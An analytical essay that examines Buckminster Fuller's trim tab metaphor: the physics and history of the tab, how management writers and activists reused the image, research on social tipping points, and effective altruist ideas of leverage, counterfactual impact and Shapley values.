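# Buckminster Fuller's trim tab metaphor and the case for high-leverage action

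## What Fuller said and how a trim tab works

A trim tab is a small hinged flap on the trailing edge of a rudder or other control surface. A light push turns the flap, the flap swings the rudder, and the rudder turns the ship. The American designer R. Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) used it as a metaphor for an individual who moves a large system. Activists and management writers later borrowed the metaphor. It also resembles the reasoning of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some people similarly argue that a small group could change how the development of AI turns out. Whether the metaphor supports these hopes depends on what Fuller claimed for it and on how the flap works in the water.

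Fuller came from a long line of New England nonconformists. Harvard expelled him, and the US Navy commissioned him during the First World War, according to a biographical note in the Online Archive of California. He became famous for the geodesic dome, a light shell built from triangles, and for the phrase "Spaceship Earth". Recognition came late, and *Design*, a 1964 Time cover story, remarked that people had taken him for a crackpot for most of his life.

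### The 1972 interview

The trim tab comes up late in a long interview that Playboy (1972) published in its February issue as *A Candid Conversation with the Visionary Architect/Inventor/Philosopher, R. Buckminster Fuller*. Fuller had been saying that each of us has a real person underneath the wrapping that others tie around us. The interviewer asked whether part of that wrapping was a sense of "the individual's impotence to affect events".

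Maria Popova reprints Fuller's answer in *Buckminster Fuller's Brilliant Metaphor for the Greatest Key to Transformation and Growth*. He begins with a large ocean liner. The whole ship goes by, then comes the rudder, and at the rudder's edge is a miniature rudder called a trim tab. Moving the trim tab takes almost no effort and "builds a low pressure that pulls the rudder around". Fuller said a "little individual" can do the same. Society may think it has left such a person behind, but someone who is "doing dynamic things mentally" can put out a foot and turn the whole ship of state, which is why Fuller said, "Call me Trim Tab."

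Quotations often stop there. Fuller went on to say that it is a mistake to go round to the other side and push on the bow. Instead, one builds the low pressure by getting rid of nonsense, of "things that don't work and aren't true", until the trim-tab motion begins. "It works every time," he added. He said that one should start with oneself and the little things one does, and that the results come only to people of great integrity. The fuller text of the interview adds that one must be helping evolution, a clause missing from Popova's version.

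In these few lines, Fuller gave two pieces of advice that are not obviously connected. He told people to work at the edge of the rudder, where the water supplies most of the force. He also told them to clear out their own errors first. He did not explain how clearing out their errors would put them at the edge of the rudder rather than somewhere along the hull.

Fuller's career also doesn't fully support the claim that "it works every time." *Bucky Fuller's Most Complex Invention May Have Been Himself*, Common Edge's review of Alec Nevala-Lee's biography *Inventor of the Future* (2022), describes a recurring pattern in which a grand idea consumed Fuller but never quite became anything lasting. The three-wheeled Dymaxion car of the early 1930s steered by its rear wheel, and at high speed the tail lifted that wheel off the road. Fuller's prefabricated houses never found a lasting market. The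 dome was an exception, but he had a good deal of help from students at several universities, who built the prototypes, and from the US military, which wanted light shelters for its radar.

Reprints disagree about which ship Fuller named. Many have the Queen Mary, while Popova has the Queen Elizabeth, its sister liner in the Cunard fleet. Judging by a Chinese translation of the whole Playboy interview, the magazine very probably printed Queen Elizabeth, and the Queen Mary was a later error. Much earlier in the interview, Fuller compares the Queen Elizabeth, lit up in harbour at night, to a floating coral reef. When he reaches the trim tab, he asks the interviewer to think of the Queen Elizabeth again, and the word "again" makes sense only if he means the same ship.

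Fuller's headstone, at Mount Auburn Cemetery in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reads "Call Me Trimtab", and the Buckminster Fuller Institute named its newsletter Trimtab, according to Make's *You are a "trim tab!"*.

### The experiment Fuller dated to 1927

Fuller said he had been testing the interviewer's question about impotence on himself for decades. In "Guinea Pig B", the introduction he wrote to *Inventions* when he was nearly 88, he describes his life as an experiment that began in 1927, when he was 32 and had a wife and a newborn child to support. He wanted to learn what an unknown individual without money could do for all humanity that great nations, great religions and private enterprise could not. He asks the same question in nearly the same words in the foreword to *Critical Path* (1981).

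His method was to build things. In *Inventions*, he writes that he would make harmful habits and arrangements obsolete through better technology "rather than by political reform". He wanted tools and shelters that did more for people with fewer pounds of material, less energy and less time. He had made a similar point to Playboy in 1972, saying that politics follows changes in the environment and does not cause them. This gives the metaphor a more definite meaning than the self-help reading does, because pushing on the bow now means trying to persuade voters and governments, while moving the trim tab means making an artifact so useful that people change their behaviour without being persuaded.

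The line about society having left the individual behind also had a practical meaning for Fuller. In the same interview, he recalls working out in 1927 that he would have to work about fifty years ahead of industry to avoid threatening anyone's interests. People would then find him interesting but not take him seriously, and they would leave him alone.

Fuller writes in *Inventions* that he was confident others in the same economic circumstances could have done everything he undertook equally well or better. He also did not think one trim tab would be enough. In *Critical Path* he writes that human survival now depends on the wisdom, knowledge and integrity of "each and every individual", and that humanity risks extinction unless each person dares to tell the truth immediately. This differs from the claim in the interview, because a ship needs only one trim tab or a few, and if everybody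 has to act, no single person has much leverage.

Fuller is the main source for how the experiment began, and he told the story in more than one way. He told Playboy that he had spent years building companies by day and drinking by night, then decided, around the birth of his second daughter in 1927, to find out what he himself thought and to devote himself to human progress. In a late conversation that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *A singular commitment*, he says he had decided that if he was going to get himself "out of the way" he had better go all the way with his own thinking. In the best-known version, he was walking by Lake Michigan one evening in late November, thinking of suicide, when he heard God tell him that he belonged to the universe and had no right to eliminate himself. Fuller later called this a "blinding revelation".

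According to the Common Edge review of Nevala-Lee's biography, Fuller had lost his post as manager of a building company by the end of August and hid this from his wife. By November he had also left the parent firm and was drinking heavily. Nevala-Lee portrays him throughout as prone to exaggeration, and Reason's review, *Buckminster Fuller Helped Inspire Our Future*, sums up the portrait as that of an "often prevaricating credit hog". The lost job and the drinking are therefore more reliable than the voice by the lake and the idea that he set out in 1927 on a planned fifty-year experiment, both of which come from Fuller's later recollections.

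### How the tab turns the rudder

The German engineer Anton Flettner applied for a German patent on the trim tab in June 1917, ten years before Fuller's experiment, and received the American patent in 1928. Some admirers still credit Fuller with the device itself. Sloww's *What in the world is a trim tab?* quotes a retelling that calls it "Bucky's invention".

Flettner's idea was to steer the rudder in the way that the rudder steers the ship. "The rudder is treated as though it were itself a ship," writes Flettner, in *Method and device for the steering of ships*. He hung a small auxiliary rudder, the tab, near the rear edge of the main rudder and left the main rudder free to swing. The sequence then runs as follows:

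1. The helmsman turns the tab to starboard, the right-hand side.
2. The passing water presses on the starboard face of the tab, while the pressure on its other face drops.
3. That difference in pressure pushes the trailing edge of the whole rudder to port, the left-hand side.
4. The rudder now stands at an angle to the flow, so the water pushes on it as well. The push on the rudder drives the stern to starboard, and the bow swings to port.

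Fuller's "low pressure" is thus half of the mechanism, and the other half is the raised pressure on the opposite face. The tab saves effort through literal leverage. It sits at the rudder's far edge, a long way from the hinge, while the water's resistance to the rudder acts through a point much nearer the hinge. A small force at the tab can therefore balance a large force from the water.

Flettner added that the tab could have a tab of its own, which would be still easier to move, "and so on". Each tab could be as small relative to the part it moves as a rudder is relative to a ship.

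The device worked at sea. The US Navy installed one on the destroyer USS Converse in April 1927 and showed it to a party of shipping men off New York that October. The crew put the rudder hard over in five seconds at full speed, and the ship's turning circle shrank by about 35 per cent, according to Marine Review's *Rudder of New Type Is Tested* (1927). The ship also stayed under control at one knot and when going astern. In *Rudder* (1928), a companion patent, Flettner put the time for an ordinary steering engine at about fifty seconds. He was writing about large steamers and had a commercial interest, so the two figures do not establish a tenfold improvement.

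Engineers would call the device Fuller described a servo tab, or Flettner rudder, rather than a trim tab. Strictly speaking, his nickname refers to the part that keeps a craft steady on its present course. The aerodynamicist Barnaby Wainfan explains the difference for aircraft in Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel*. A pilot uses a trim tab to hold the elevator or rudder in position without having to keep pressing on the stick or pedals. A servo tab helps to move the main surface, or moves it unaided. On several very large aircraft of the 1940s, the pilot's controls were connected only to the tabs, because nobody was strong enough to move the main surfaces directly.

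### The hinge moment

The contest between tab and rudder comes down to one quantity, the hinge moment, which is the turning effect of the water about the rudder's hinge. It is also what a helmsman has to overcome to turn a rudder directly, and on aircraft it increases dramatically with size and speed, as a writer for Flying explains. For small angles a standard approximation is

H = ½ρV²Sc(b₂δ + b₃t)

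where H is the hinge moment, ρ the density of the water, V the speed of the water past the rudder, S the rudder's area and c its chord, meaning its length from front edge to back edge. The angle of the rudder to the flow is δ, and t is the angle of the tab to the rudder, with starboard positive for both. The coefficients b₂ and b₃ depend on the shape of the rudder and the tab, and they measure how strongly each angle twists the rudder. Both are negative here. A negative b₂ means that the water pushes a turned rudder back towards the middle. A negative b₃ means that a tab turned to starboard pushes the rudder to port.

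Suppose that b₂ = −0.30 and b₃ = −0.15 per radian. A rudder that is free to turn will swing until H = 0, the same condition engineers at Virginia Tech use to find where a free elevator floats. The bracket must then be zero, so −0.30δ = 0.15t and δ = −0.5t. If the tab is turned ten degrees to starboard, the rudder comes to rest five degrees to port.

That answer doesn't depend on speed, but speed determines how hard the water pushes the rudder toward that position. For a centred rudder with an area of 20 square metres and a chord of 4 metres, in seawater moving past at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots), turning the tab ten degrees produces a hinge moment of about 107,000 newton-metres. This is the same as eleven tonnes hanging from an arm one metre long. At 1 metre per second the hinge moment is a hundredth of that, and friction in the bearings may be enough to stop the rudder from moving.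 At zero speed the hinge moment is zero at every angle, so the tab has no effect.

The formula also explains why moving the tab takes "almost no effort". A tab as tall as the rudder, with a fifth of its chord, also has a fifth of its area. The product Sc is then 25 times smaller and, with similar coefficients, so is the moment that the helmsman works against. The water supplies the rest of the moment needed to turn the rudder. Fuller was right about the helmsman's small effort, but he left out the engines, which drive the ship through the water and make this possible.

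It may also be wrong about the liner. According to Marine Review, the largest liners with a Flettner rudder in 1927 were 9,000 tons. The Queen Elizabeth, too big for the Panama and Suez canals, was much larger. Large steamers of Flettner's day turned their rudders with heavy powered steering engines. In *Rudder*, he proposed a tab for such ships as well, but the engine still turns the rudder, and a rod or cable from the hull shifts the tab so that the water helps turn it. There is no known evidence that either Queen had even that kind of tab. The liner is best taken as Fuller's illustration, and the destroyer Converse is a better example of a ship that a tab actually steered.

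### Four conditions

A trim tab can turn a ship only when the ship is moving. The tab supplies almost none of the energy, so it can only redirect motion that something else powers. Fuller took the motion for granted. He thought evolution was carrying humanity along, and in *Critical Path* he calls it "irrevocably intent" on uniting the species and making it prosper.

The tab also has to be in the right place. Flettner could attach it to the rudder's rear edge or mount it some way behind, because both positions give it a long lever arm. If the same flap were close to the rudder's hinge, b₃ would shrink towards zero, and the same effort from the helmsman would barely move the rudder. A part doesn't have leverage just because it is small, and most small parts of a ship have no effect on its course.

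The rudder must be free to swing. If a steering engine clamps it in the middle, δ stays at zero whatever the tab does, and the tab only adds to the load on the machinery. Flettner drew guards and lattices to keep floating debris from jamming the parts. A control surface that swings freely can also be dangerous. Wainfan warns in Kitplanes that too powerful a servo tab can drive the surface to its stop and leave an aircraft uncontrollable. A loose tab can flutter and shake the whole surface to pieces. In 2011, worn locknut inserts in the elevator trim tab system of the racing aircraft Galloping Ghost led to a crash that killed the pilot and spectators on the ground.

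Finally, the helmsman has to know which way to turn the tab. It turns to starboard to move the rudder to port. A second tab that steers the first reverses the direction again, so a helmsman who miscounts the tabs will steer the ship the wrong way, and little force is needed to do it. When the ship goes astern, the flow reverses, and Flettner needed extra gearing to handle this. He also found that shifts in the current could keep moving the rudder off its angle, so he added toothed gears that turned the tab back as the rudder came round.

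Fuller's answer to the question of which direction to push was that one must be "helping evolution," which works only for someone who can tell where evolution is going. His own foreword to *Critical Path* gives reason to doubt that people can. He writes that he had known many people with the power to affect human affairs in major ways, and that their decisions had combined with thousands of others, and with unforeseen events, to produce results none of them had contemplated.

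## How the image spread and what evidence says about leverage points

### Business executives as the tab

In *The Trimtab Factor* (1984), a book built around Fuller's metaphor, the California businessman Harold Willens argued that business executives could be the tab that turns the nuclear arms race. Willens had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a Marine intelligence officer early in the American occupation of Japan, according to Multinational Monitor's *Businessmen, and Greenham Common Women* (1984). He described the ship more carefully than Fuller did, writing that "some large ships" used to have a trim tab that one person could turn.

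Willens compared the United States to a company with a good product but in a dangerous position, and he asked executives to think of themselves as its consultants. He told them that their experience and "potential for political persuasiveness" put them in a unique position (Kirkus Reviews, *The Trimtab Factor*). A small push from business would move public opinion, the rudder in this metaphor, and public opinion would then change policy (Preston, 1984). Willens wanted the United States to suspend nuclear tests first, then flight tests of delivery systems, then the deployment of new weapons, and finally to ban the production of warheads and the material for them.

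Willens chose executives because business had long resisted the peace movement, so its support would be harder to discount. He had already seen this work on a small scale as co-founder of a group of executives against the Vietnam War. According to The Nation's *Harold Willens*, he later recalled with delight that President Johnson could not dismiss them as "softheaded".

His greatest success came before the book, in November 1982, when more than 3.8 million Californians voted for a nuclear freeze initiative whose campaign he chaired. The measure only required the governor to pass the voters' request on to Washington. The House of Representatives voted for a freeze in 1983. But *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, from NuclearBan.US, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, concedes that American nuclear policy did not change between 1981 and 1984.

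Policy changed in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty and agreed to scrap their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Historians disagree about why. George Bush claimed in 1992 that the government had not listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd". In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the historian Lawrence Wittner uses interviews with Reagan-era officials to argue that they did listen to critics of the arms race. Reagan recalled that his proposal to eliminate these missiles grew out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", in a passage that History News Network reprints. If Wittner is right, protest helped, but the protests were very large. Perhaps a million people or more marched in New York in June 1982. No known evidence shows that executives made the difference.

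### Hidden leverage and personal initiative

Peter Senge, who taught management at MIT, used the trim tab in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) to make a different point, that it is hard to guess where the tab is. Fuller had called pushing on the bow a mistake, and Senge thought people who knew nothing about moving water would naturally make that mistake if they wanted to turn an oil tanker.

Senge thought organisations were similar. The eighth of his "laws" of systems thinking, reproduced in Leading Sapiens' *Laws of systems thinking*, is that a small change can have a large effect, but that the places where it would do so are usually hard to spot. He explained that causes in a complex system tend to be far from their effects in time and place. For example, when sales fall because a product is losing its appeal, a company may cut the price and advertise more. Customers come back for a while,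 but the campaign uses up money that would have paid for quick delivery and careful inspection, so service gets worse and more customers leave. Senge admitted that there are no simple rules for finding a better place to act. Since most of the work is then in finding the trim tab, the metaphor becomes much less encouraging than Fuller's claim that "it works every time".

In *The 8th Habit* (2004), Stephen Covey turns the metaphor into advice for employees. He writes that people in any organisation can spread their influence "no matter what position they hold". He advises them to start with what they can already affect, which he calls their Circle of Influence, and to act at its outer edge so that it grows. He lists seven levels of initiative, from waiting for instructions to simply doing the task, and suggests choosing a level based on how much control one has over the task.

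Covey's main example doesn't fit his claim very well. He was advising twenty insurance agents who complained that their company's training was useless. On his advice, they sent two representatives to the chief executive and the head of training. The two described the executives' own concerns until the executives felt understood, and only then proposed a pilot programme. The executives adopted the plan across the whole company at once. But these were among the company's top agents, and Covey says they could get a meeting with anyone they chose. A new clerk with the same complaint and tact would not have had that access.

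Cremer's *'Trim tab' your way to success* describes an example from Covey's workshops that has the same problem. New York officials cracked down on fare dodging and graffiti on the subway, and crime of all kinds then fell sharply. Criminologists still argue about how much of the fall the crackdown explains, since crime also fell in cities that policed differently. Even if Covey is right about the cause, the officials were already in charge of the subway.

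### Anyone, or people in certain places

By this time, the metaphor could mean either that anybody can be a trim tab by deciding to act, or that only people in certain places can, in which case the skill lies in finding or reaching those places.

Admirers of Fuller mostly prefer the first meaning. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Trimtab* (2003), an issue of its newsletter, profiles designers and teachers who reorganised their lives around his ideas. One of them, Jay Baldwin, heard Fuller lecture in 1952 and resolved to make his own life an experiment, following Fuller, who called himself a "guinea pig". The actor Jeff Bridges explained the tab and the rudder on television in January 2019, when he accepted a lifetime award at the Golden Globes. He told viewers that they were all trim tabs and could turn the ship towards love and a healthy planet.

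Amy Edmondson, who once worked for Fuller as an engineer, combines the two meanings. In a passage on climate change in the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Thinking like a Trimtab* (2014), she says that "anyone can act as a trim tab", but she directs her advice at business leaders, telling them not to wait for the rest of their industry. She grants that in a social system it is hard to know exactly how one company's actions will influence others.

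The Australian funder Simon Holmes à Court named his family's charity the Trimtab Foundation. In *The biggest impact you can have* (2023), published by his group Climate 200, he points out that Australians gave $1.4 billion to 639 climate and environment organisations between 2009 and 2018, while their government abolished the carbon price. Applying the metaphor's second meaning, he concluded that parliament was the place to push, and Climate 200 backed independent candidates. Six new independent MPs and one new independent senator won seats in the 2022 election. His plan is much more specific than Bridges's and easier to check. Labor won a lower-house majority in the same election, so the government could pass laws there without the six MPs. The senator had more leverage, because Labor sometimes needed one more vote in the upper house.

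### Meadows's ranking of leverage points

Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who built computer models of the world economy, made the best-known attempt to identify the places in a system where a small change can produce a large change in the whole. Her *Leverage Points* (1999) ranks twelve kinds of these places.

Parameters, which are numbers such as tax rates, subsidies and safety standards, rank lowest on the list. The sizes of stocks, the physical layout of the system and the length of its delays rank just above them. Feedback loops and who gets which information are in the middle. The rules, the system's power to reorganise itself and its goals rank higher. The paradigm, the set of shared beliefs from which the goals and rules arise, ranks second, and the ability to step outside any paradigm ranks first.

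Taxes show the difference between the two ends. A government that changes a tax rate changes a parameter. Meadows writes that Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded this kind of modelling, used to say it doesn't matter how a country writes its tax law. People share an idea of a fair tax burden, and they bring actual payments close to it through cheating, exemptions and constant complaint. Changing that idea would change what people pay under almost any law.

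The ranking also bears on whether one person can act as a trim tab. Meadows thought that replacing the people in a system usually changes little, because the newcomers fit into the same structure. The exception is a new leader at the top, who can change the system's goal. Her example is Ronald Reagan, who repeatedly said that the aim was to get government "off our backs" and so shifted public debate in the United States and beyond. But she adds that larger changes already under way, including the growing power of corporations, let him do this.

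Two features of Meadows's list limit what it can prove. First, she based it on years of work with models, not on measurements of how much change each kind of action produces. She first wrote it on a flip chart, in irritation, at a meeting about world trade rules, and she calls the order tentative. Second, she warns that the higher a leverage point is, the more the system will resist changing it. On Fuller's ship, by contrast, the part with the most effect is also the easiest to move. If people resist a change of paradigm more than a change in tax rates, then trying to change a paradigm may produce little change per unit of effort, even if succeeding would have a huge effect.

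People can agree on where the trim tab is and still disagree about which way to turn it. Meadows also reports, near the start of the essay, that Forrester often analysed a company, found a leverage point, and then discovered that the staff already knew about it and were pushing it hard in the wrong direction. His model of the whole world led him to think that leaders were making the same mistake with economic growth. He thought they were right to see growth as the key to poverty, hunger and environmental damage, but that they should be slowing it down. The economist William Nordhaus attacked that model in 1973 for having almost no data behind it, so the leaders may have been pushing the right way.

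### Who starts a cascade

Researchers can test both the idea that anyone can turn the ship and the rival idea that it takes a special kind of person. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) simulated populations of 10,000 people, each of whom adopts something new once the share of their contacts who have adopted it reaches a personal threshold. The threshold averages 0.18 in the main example. The simulation starts with one adopter and counts how many others follow. Watts and Dodds defined "influentials" as the 10 per cent of people who directly influence the most others.

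When the average person influenced three others, an influential reached about six. Yet the cascades that influentials started were barely larger than those started by average people.

The threshold rule helps explain this. A person who listens to k others will follow a single adopter only if 1/k is at least the threshold. With a threshold of 0.18, someone with five contacts will switch after one of them does, because 1/5 is 0.20, but someone with six won't, because 1/6 is about 0.17. In this model, well-connected people are therefore harder to persuade, and a change spreads through people who need only one contact to persuade them. A large cascade can start only if enough of these people are linked to one another to form a critical mass, and then almost anyone can set it off. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind, heat and dry wood, and hardly at all on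 the spark.

They then made the model more favorable to influentials. In one version, the best-connected person influenced 119 others, about 40 times the average. When conditions only just allowed cascades, the best-connected tenth now started cascades more than ten times as large as those started by average people, while directly influencing only about six times as many people. But cascades in this unequal population were smaller on average than in the original one. In another version, where ideas spread like an infection, without thresholds, influentials never had an effect in proportion to their reach.

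An ordinary person acting as a trim tab can start a very large change, but only when the population is ready, and in that case many other people could have started it too. Watts and Dodds add that once a change has happened, it is easy to credit whoever came first with special powers.

These are simulations, and Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* notes that nobody knows much about who influences whom in real life. The models also cover only personal influence between acquaintances, as Watts and Dodds deliberately left out media figures and the heads of organisations. Their results are evidence against the idea that some friends or neighbours are specially gifted at influencing others, but they provide little evidence about Willens's executives or Reagan.

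### How many people it takes

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added their own people, who stuck to a different name whatever happened.

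The outcome depended sharply on the size of this committed minority. In the five groups where it was below 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where it was between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the others switched. In the groups just above 25 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent of them did. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

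That extra person is a misleading example of a trim tab. In a group of 24, a quarter is six people, and the sixth can tip the group only because five others are already insisting on the same name. Any of the six could equally claim to have tipped it. One person alone would be about 4 per cent of the group, far below any share that worked.

The leverage is also modest. If a quarter of a group converts everyone else, each committed member has converted three people on average. This ratio doesn't grow with the size of the group. In the computer model that Centola and colleagues used to predict the tipping point, the share of committed people needed stayed about the same for populations from 20 to 100,000. At that share, changing a convention in a town of 100,000 would take roughly 25,000 committed people.

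The 25 per cent figure may not carry over to real towns. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect it to be universal, and earlier estimates for other settings ran from 10 to 40 per cent. Their participants had no attachment to the name they were using, met one another at random, and had their pay depend only on matching. People who care about a custom may keep it longer, although adding a bias towards the old convention raised the predicted tipping point only slightly. Every participant also had equal power, so the experiment didn't test what an official or an owner could do alone.

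The committed minority in the experiment were working for the researchers and did not believe in the new name. Centola and colleagues point to a possible parallel in China, where the government has encouraged small groups to join online discussions anonymously and steer them towards national pride and away from grievances.

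## Leverage and counterfactual impact in effective altruism

The committed minorities in Centola's experiment had to be large because each member converted only about three other people. Effective altruists hope for much more leverage, and one way they seek it is to direct more resources than they have themselves. If a woman who could do a useful job herself persuades two equally able people to do it instead, twice as much work gets done. The idea resembles Fuller's, but there is no known evidence that effective altruists took it from him.

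A multiplier like this is easy to overstate, because the two recruits would probably have done something useful anyway. In *Shapley values*, the researcher Nuño Sempere (2019) gives a made-up example with two real charities. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, which prompts the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The Gates money would have done $200,000 worth of good elsewhere, so the first million produced $1.2 million worth of good rather than $1.4 million.

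### Recruiting helpers or moving the powerful

The Kenyan environmentalist Wangari Maathai used to tell a story about a forest fire. The animals stand at the edge of the forest and watch, except for a hummingbird, which carries water from a stream to the fire one drop at a time. The elephant asks what the hummingbird can possibly achieve, and it answers that it is doing the best it can.

A hummingbird that wanted more leverage could recruit other hummingbirds, each adding one drop per trip. It could also pester the elephant, whose trunk holds about eight litres, or 160,000 drops at twenty drops per millilitre. Fuller's trim tab works more like pestering the elephant than recruiting hummingbirds, because most of the force comes from the water.

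An actor can have this kind of power without being large. A national food regulator may have a few dozen staff and a modest budget, yet nobody can sell cultivated meat in the country without its approval. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, civil rights organisers used boycotts and sit-ins against the white-owned businesses that the city government listened to. They didn't need to win over most of the city, but they did need enough people for a boycott to hurt those businesses, so Birmingham is an example of a group influencing a much larger institution, not of one person doing it alone.

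The hard part is knowing which large institutions will change. A campaigner can work out from research that supermarkets are central to what people eat, but usually has to approach a supermarket to learn whether it will change anything this year.

### How much the options differ

Looking for leverage is only worthwhile if some options are much better than others. Many effective altruists say that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few options do most of the good. The claim goes back to a 2013 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord on 107 health programmes in poor countries. According to *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a review by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, the median programme saved 5 years of healthy life per $1,000, while the best 2.5 per cent saved 250.

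That is a factor of about 50, but the best 2.5 per cent of 107 programmes is only about three. A donor who picked at random would get the mean of 23 years on average, so finding the very best multiplies the result by about 11. Even that is probably too high, because cost-effectiveness estimates are noisy and a programme can reach the top of a list partly through overestimation. 80,000 Hours guesses that the best measurable programmes in a field are about 3 to 10 times better than the mean. Brian Tomasik, another writer in the movement, suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 within a single field.

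In a database of about 370 American social programmes, roughly 70 left people worse off, and a few of those did far more damage than the rest. Picking an option with large effects is therefore useful only if you also know whether those effects are good or bad. The companies Forrester studied had the same difficulty with their leverage points.

Ord's figures compare programmes and don't measure whether some people are exceptional. Anyone with $1,000 can give it to the best programme on the list. To that extent, the figures support the view that anybody can have leverage if somebody has done the research.

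In *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (a power law is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution), Sarah Weiler (2024) originally wrote that there are no massive differences in impact between interventions, organisations or individuals that do significant good. Her main reason was that every result has many contributors. The inventors of the polio vaccine needed parents and teachers, and later they needed people to distribute the vaccine, people to give the injections and a public willing to have them. If all these people share the credit, nobody's share is enormous.

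A reader, Jeff Kaufman, asked Weiler to compare two people in jobs that neither help nor harm anyone, one giving $100,000 a year to effective charities and the other $1,000. Weiler agreed that the first does 100 times as much good, other things being equal. She revised the essay about two weeks after publishing it, and now calls the claim of massive differences "complicated and possibly problematic". She accepts that counterfactual impact follows a power law for some decisions, but still thinks that counting everyone who helped would make the differences smaller.

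Kaufman's example shows that people can differ a lot in impact, but not that they differ in leverage, because both donors do the same amount of good per dollar and one has more dollars. A better test is Weiler's own example of the American president, who can do little without Congress, officials and public support. In the comments on Weiler's essay, one reader replied that there is only one president but more than five hundred members of Congress. Another guessed that a president's lifetime impact is about 100 times an average member's. These are guesses, but they fit what Meadows wrote about leaders at the top of a system.

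Weiler has a separate worry that still applies after her revision. She thinks that talk of exceptional impact discourages people from voting, protesting and signing petitions, which achieve something only when many people keep doing them. People who reasoned this way in Centola's experiment would have stayed out of the minority, and the minority would have failed.

### What would have happened anyway

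Effective altruists usually measure an act by its counterfactual impact:

counterfactual impact = V(with the act) − V(without it)

An action's counterfactual impact is the value of the outcome with the action minus the value of the outcome without it. People can often observe the first value, but they have to guess the second because it describes a world that never existed.

Jobs are the standard example. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to have saved 100 people, but if she had turned the job down, the hospital might have hired someone else. This is replaceability. If someone else would have done the same thing equally well with probability r, the act makes no difference with probability r and a difference of V otherwise, so

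expected impact = (1 − r)V

With V = 100 lives and r = 0.9, the surgeon's expected impact is 10 lives.

80,000 Hours used to teach this argument but later largely backed away from it. The formula is correct if its assumptions hold, but 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that they often don't. The hospital might not find anyone else at the same salary, which lowers r. The surgeon was presumably the best candidate, so her replacement would have done the job less well. If she takes the post, the person she beats can also do good elsewhere.

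These corrections can change the answer a lot. Suppose the replacement would have saved only 80 of the 100 patients. The expected impact is then 100 − 0.9 × 80, or 28 lives. Suppose also that the displaced surgeon goes to a short-staffed hospital and saves 30 people who would otherwise have died. That adds 0.9 × 30, or 27, for a total of 55. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how widely the estimate can vary with the same r, in this case from 10 to 55 lives.

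Some people had used the simple version of the argument to dismiss jobs at good charities, reasoning that somebody else would take them. Others had used it to excuse harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting the argument misleadingly and for taking too long to correct it.

### What Fuller added

Fuller's best-known success, the geodesic dome, is a good test of replaceability because someone else had already built a similar one. In the first half of the 1920s, a team under Walther Bauersfeld, chief engineer of the optical company Carl Zeiss, built a geodesic-type dome for a planetarium projector on the roof of the company's works in Jena, Germany. A larger planetarium dome opened to the public in the town in July 1926, about twenty years before Fuller started working on domes.

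So Fuller's counterfactual impact can't include the basic idea. He did name the dome, patent his version in the United States in 1954 and keep promoting it as a light shelter for almost any purpose. In 1983 he put the number of geodesic domes worldwide at 300,000. Even if his count is right, he doesn't deserve credit for all of them, because the American military would have paid someone else for its radar shelters. But the Jena dome had been standing for two decades without anyone turning it into a mass-produced shelter, which suggests that Fuller was not easy to replace. If someone else would have done the same ten years later, his impact was ten years' use of the domes, minus the use people would have got from tents and sheds in the meantime.

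In *Guinea Pig B*, Fuller urges readers to take up tasks that need doing, that are "not to the best of your knowledge being attended to by others" and that have no capital behind them. This is close to the effective altruist test of neglectedness, which favors problems that get little attention or money because the first efforts on a problem usually achieve more than later ones. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the money spent, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Another dollar would then do 100 times as much good for a problem that gets $1 million a year as for an equally large and equally solvable problem that gets $100 million.

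Effective altruists consider a problem's size and solvability alongside its neglectedness, since people may be ignoring a task because it can't be done. In that sentence, Fuller does say that the task must need doing, but he gives no way to rank one needed task above another. "To the best of your knowledge" can also be a weak safeguard, because an American designer in the 1940s could easily have missed a planetarium in Jena.

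Fuller's remark that others could have done his work "equally well or better" does not show that he was replaceable, because r is the probability that someone else *would* have done the work, and people never do many of the things they could do. Fuller also writes that he "had no competition", since nobody else thought the project practical or profitable. If both statements are true, he had ordinary abilities and a large counterfactual impact, which is the best case for his claim that an average person can be a trim tab. His evidence for the lack of competition is mostly his own word, and the claim is only partly true for the dome.

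### Who gets the credit

When several people work together, their counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the good they did. Suppose that three contributors produce a result worth 90 and that all three are necessary. If any one of them had not contributed, the result would have been 0, so each has a counterfactual impact of 90. The three impacts add up to 270, three times the value of the result.

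Now suppose there are two contributors and either would have been enough. Taking one away changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, although together they produced 90. Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who on this measure contributed nothing, because they invented calculus independently at about the same time.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both results. It works as follows:

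1. List every order in which the contributors could have joined.
2. In each order, write down how much each contributor adds on joining.
3. Average these amounts for each contributor.

With three necessary contributors there are six orders. Whoever joins last adds 90 and the others add 0. Each contributor comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 30. When either of two people is enough, whoever joins first adds 90, and each of them comes first half the time, so each gets 45. In symbols, contributor i receives

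φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of contributors, S is any group of them that leaves out i, s is the size of that group and v is the value the group produces. The sum runs over all such groups.

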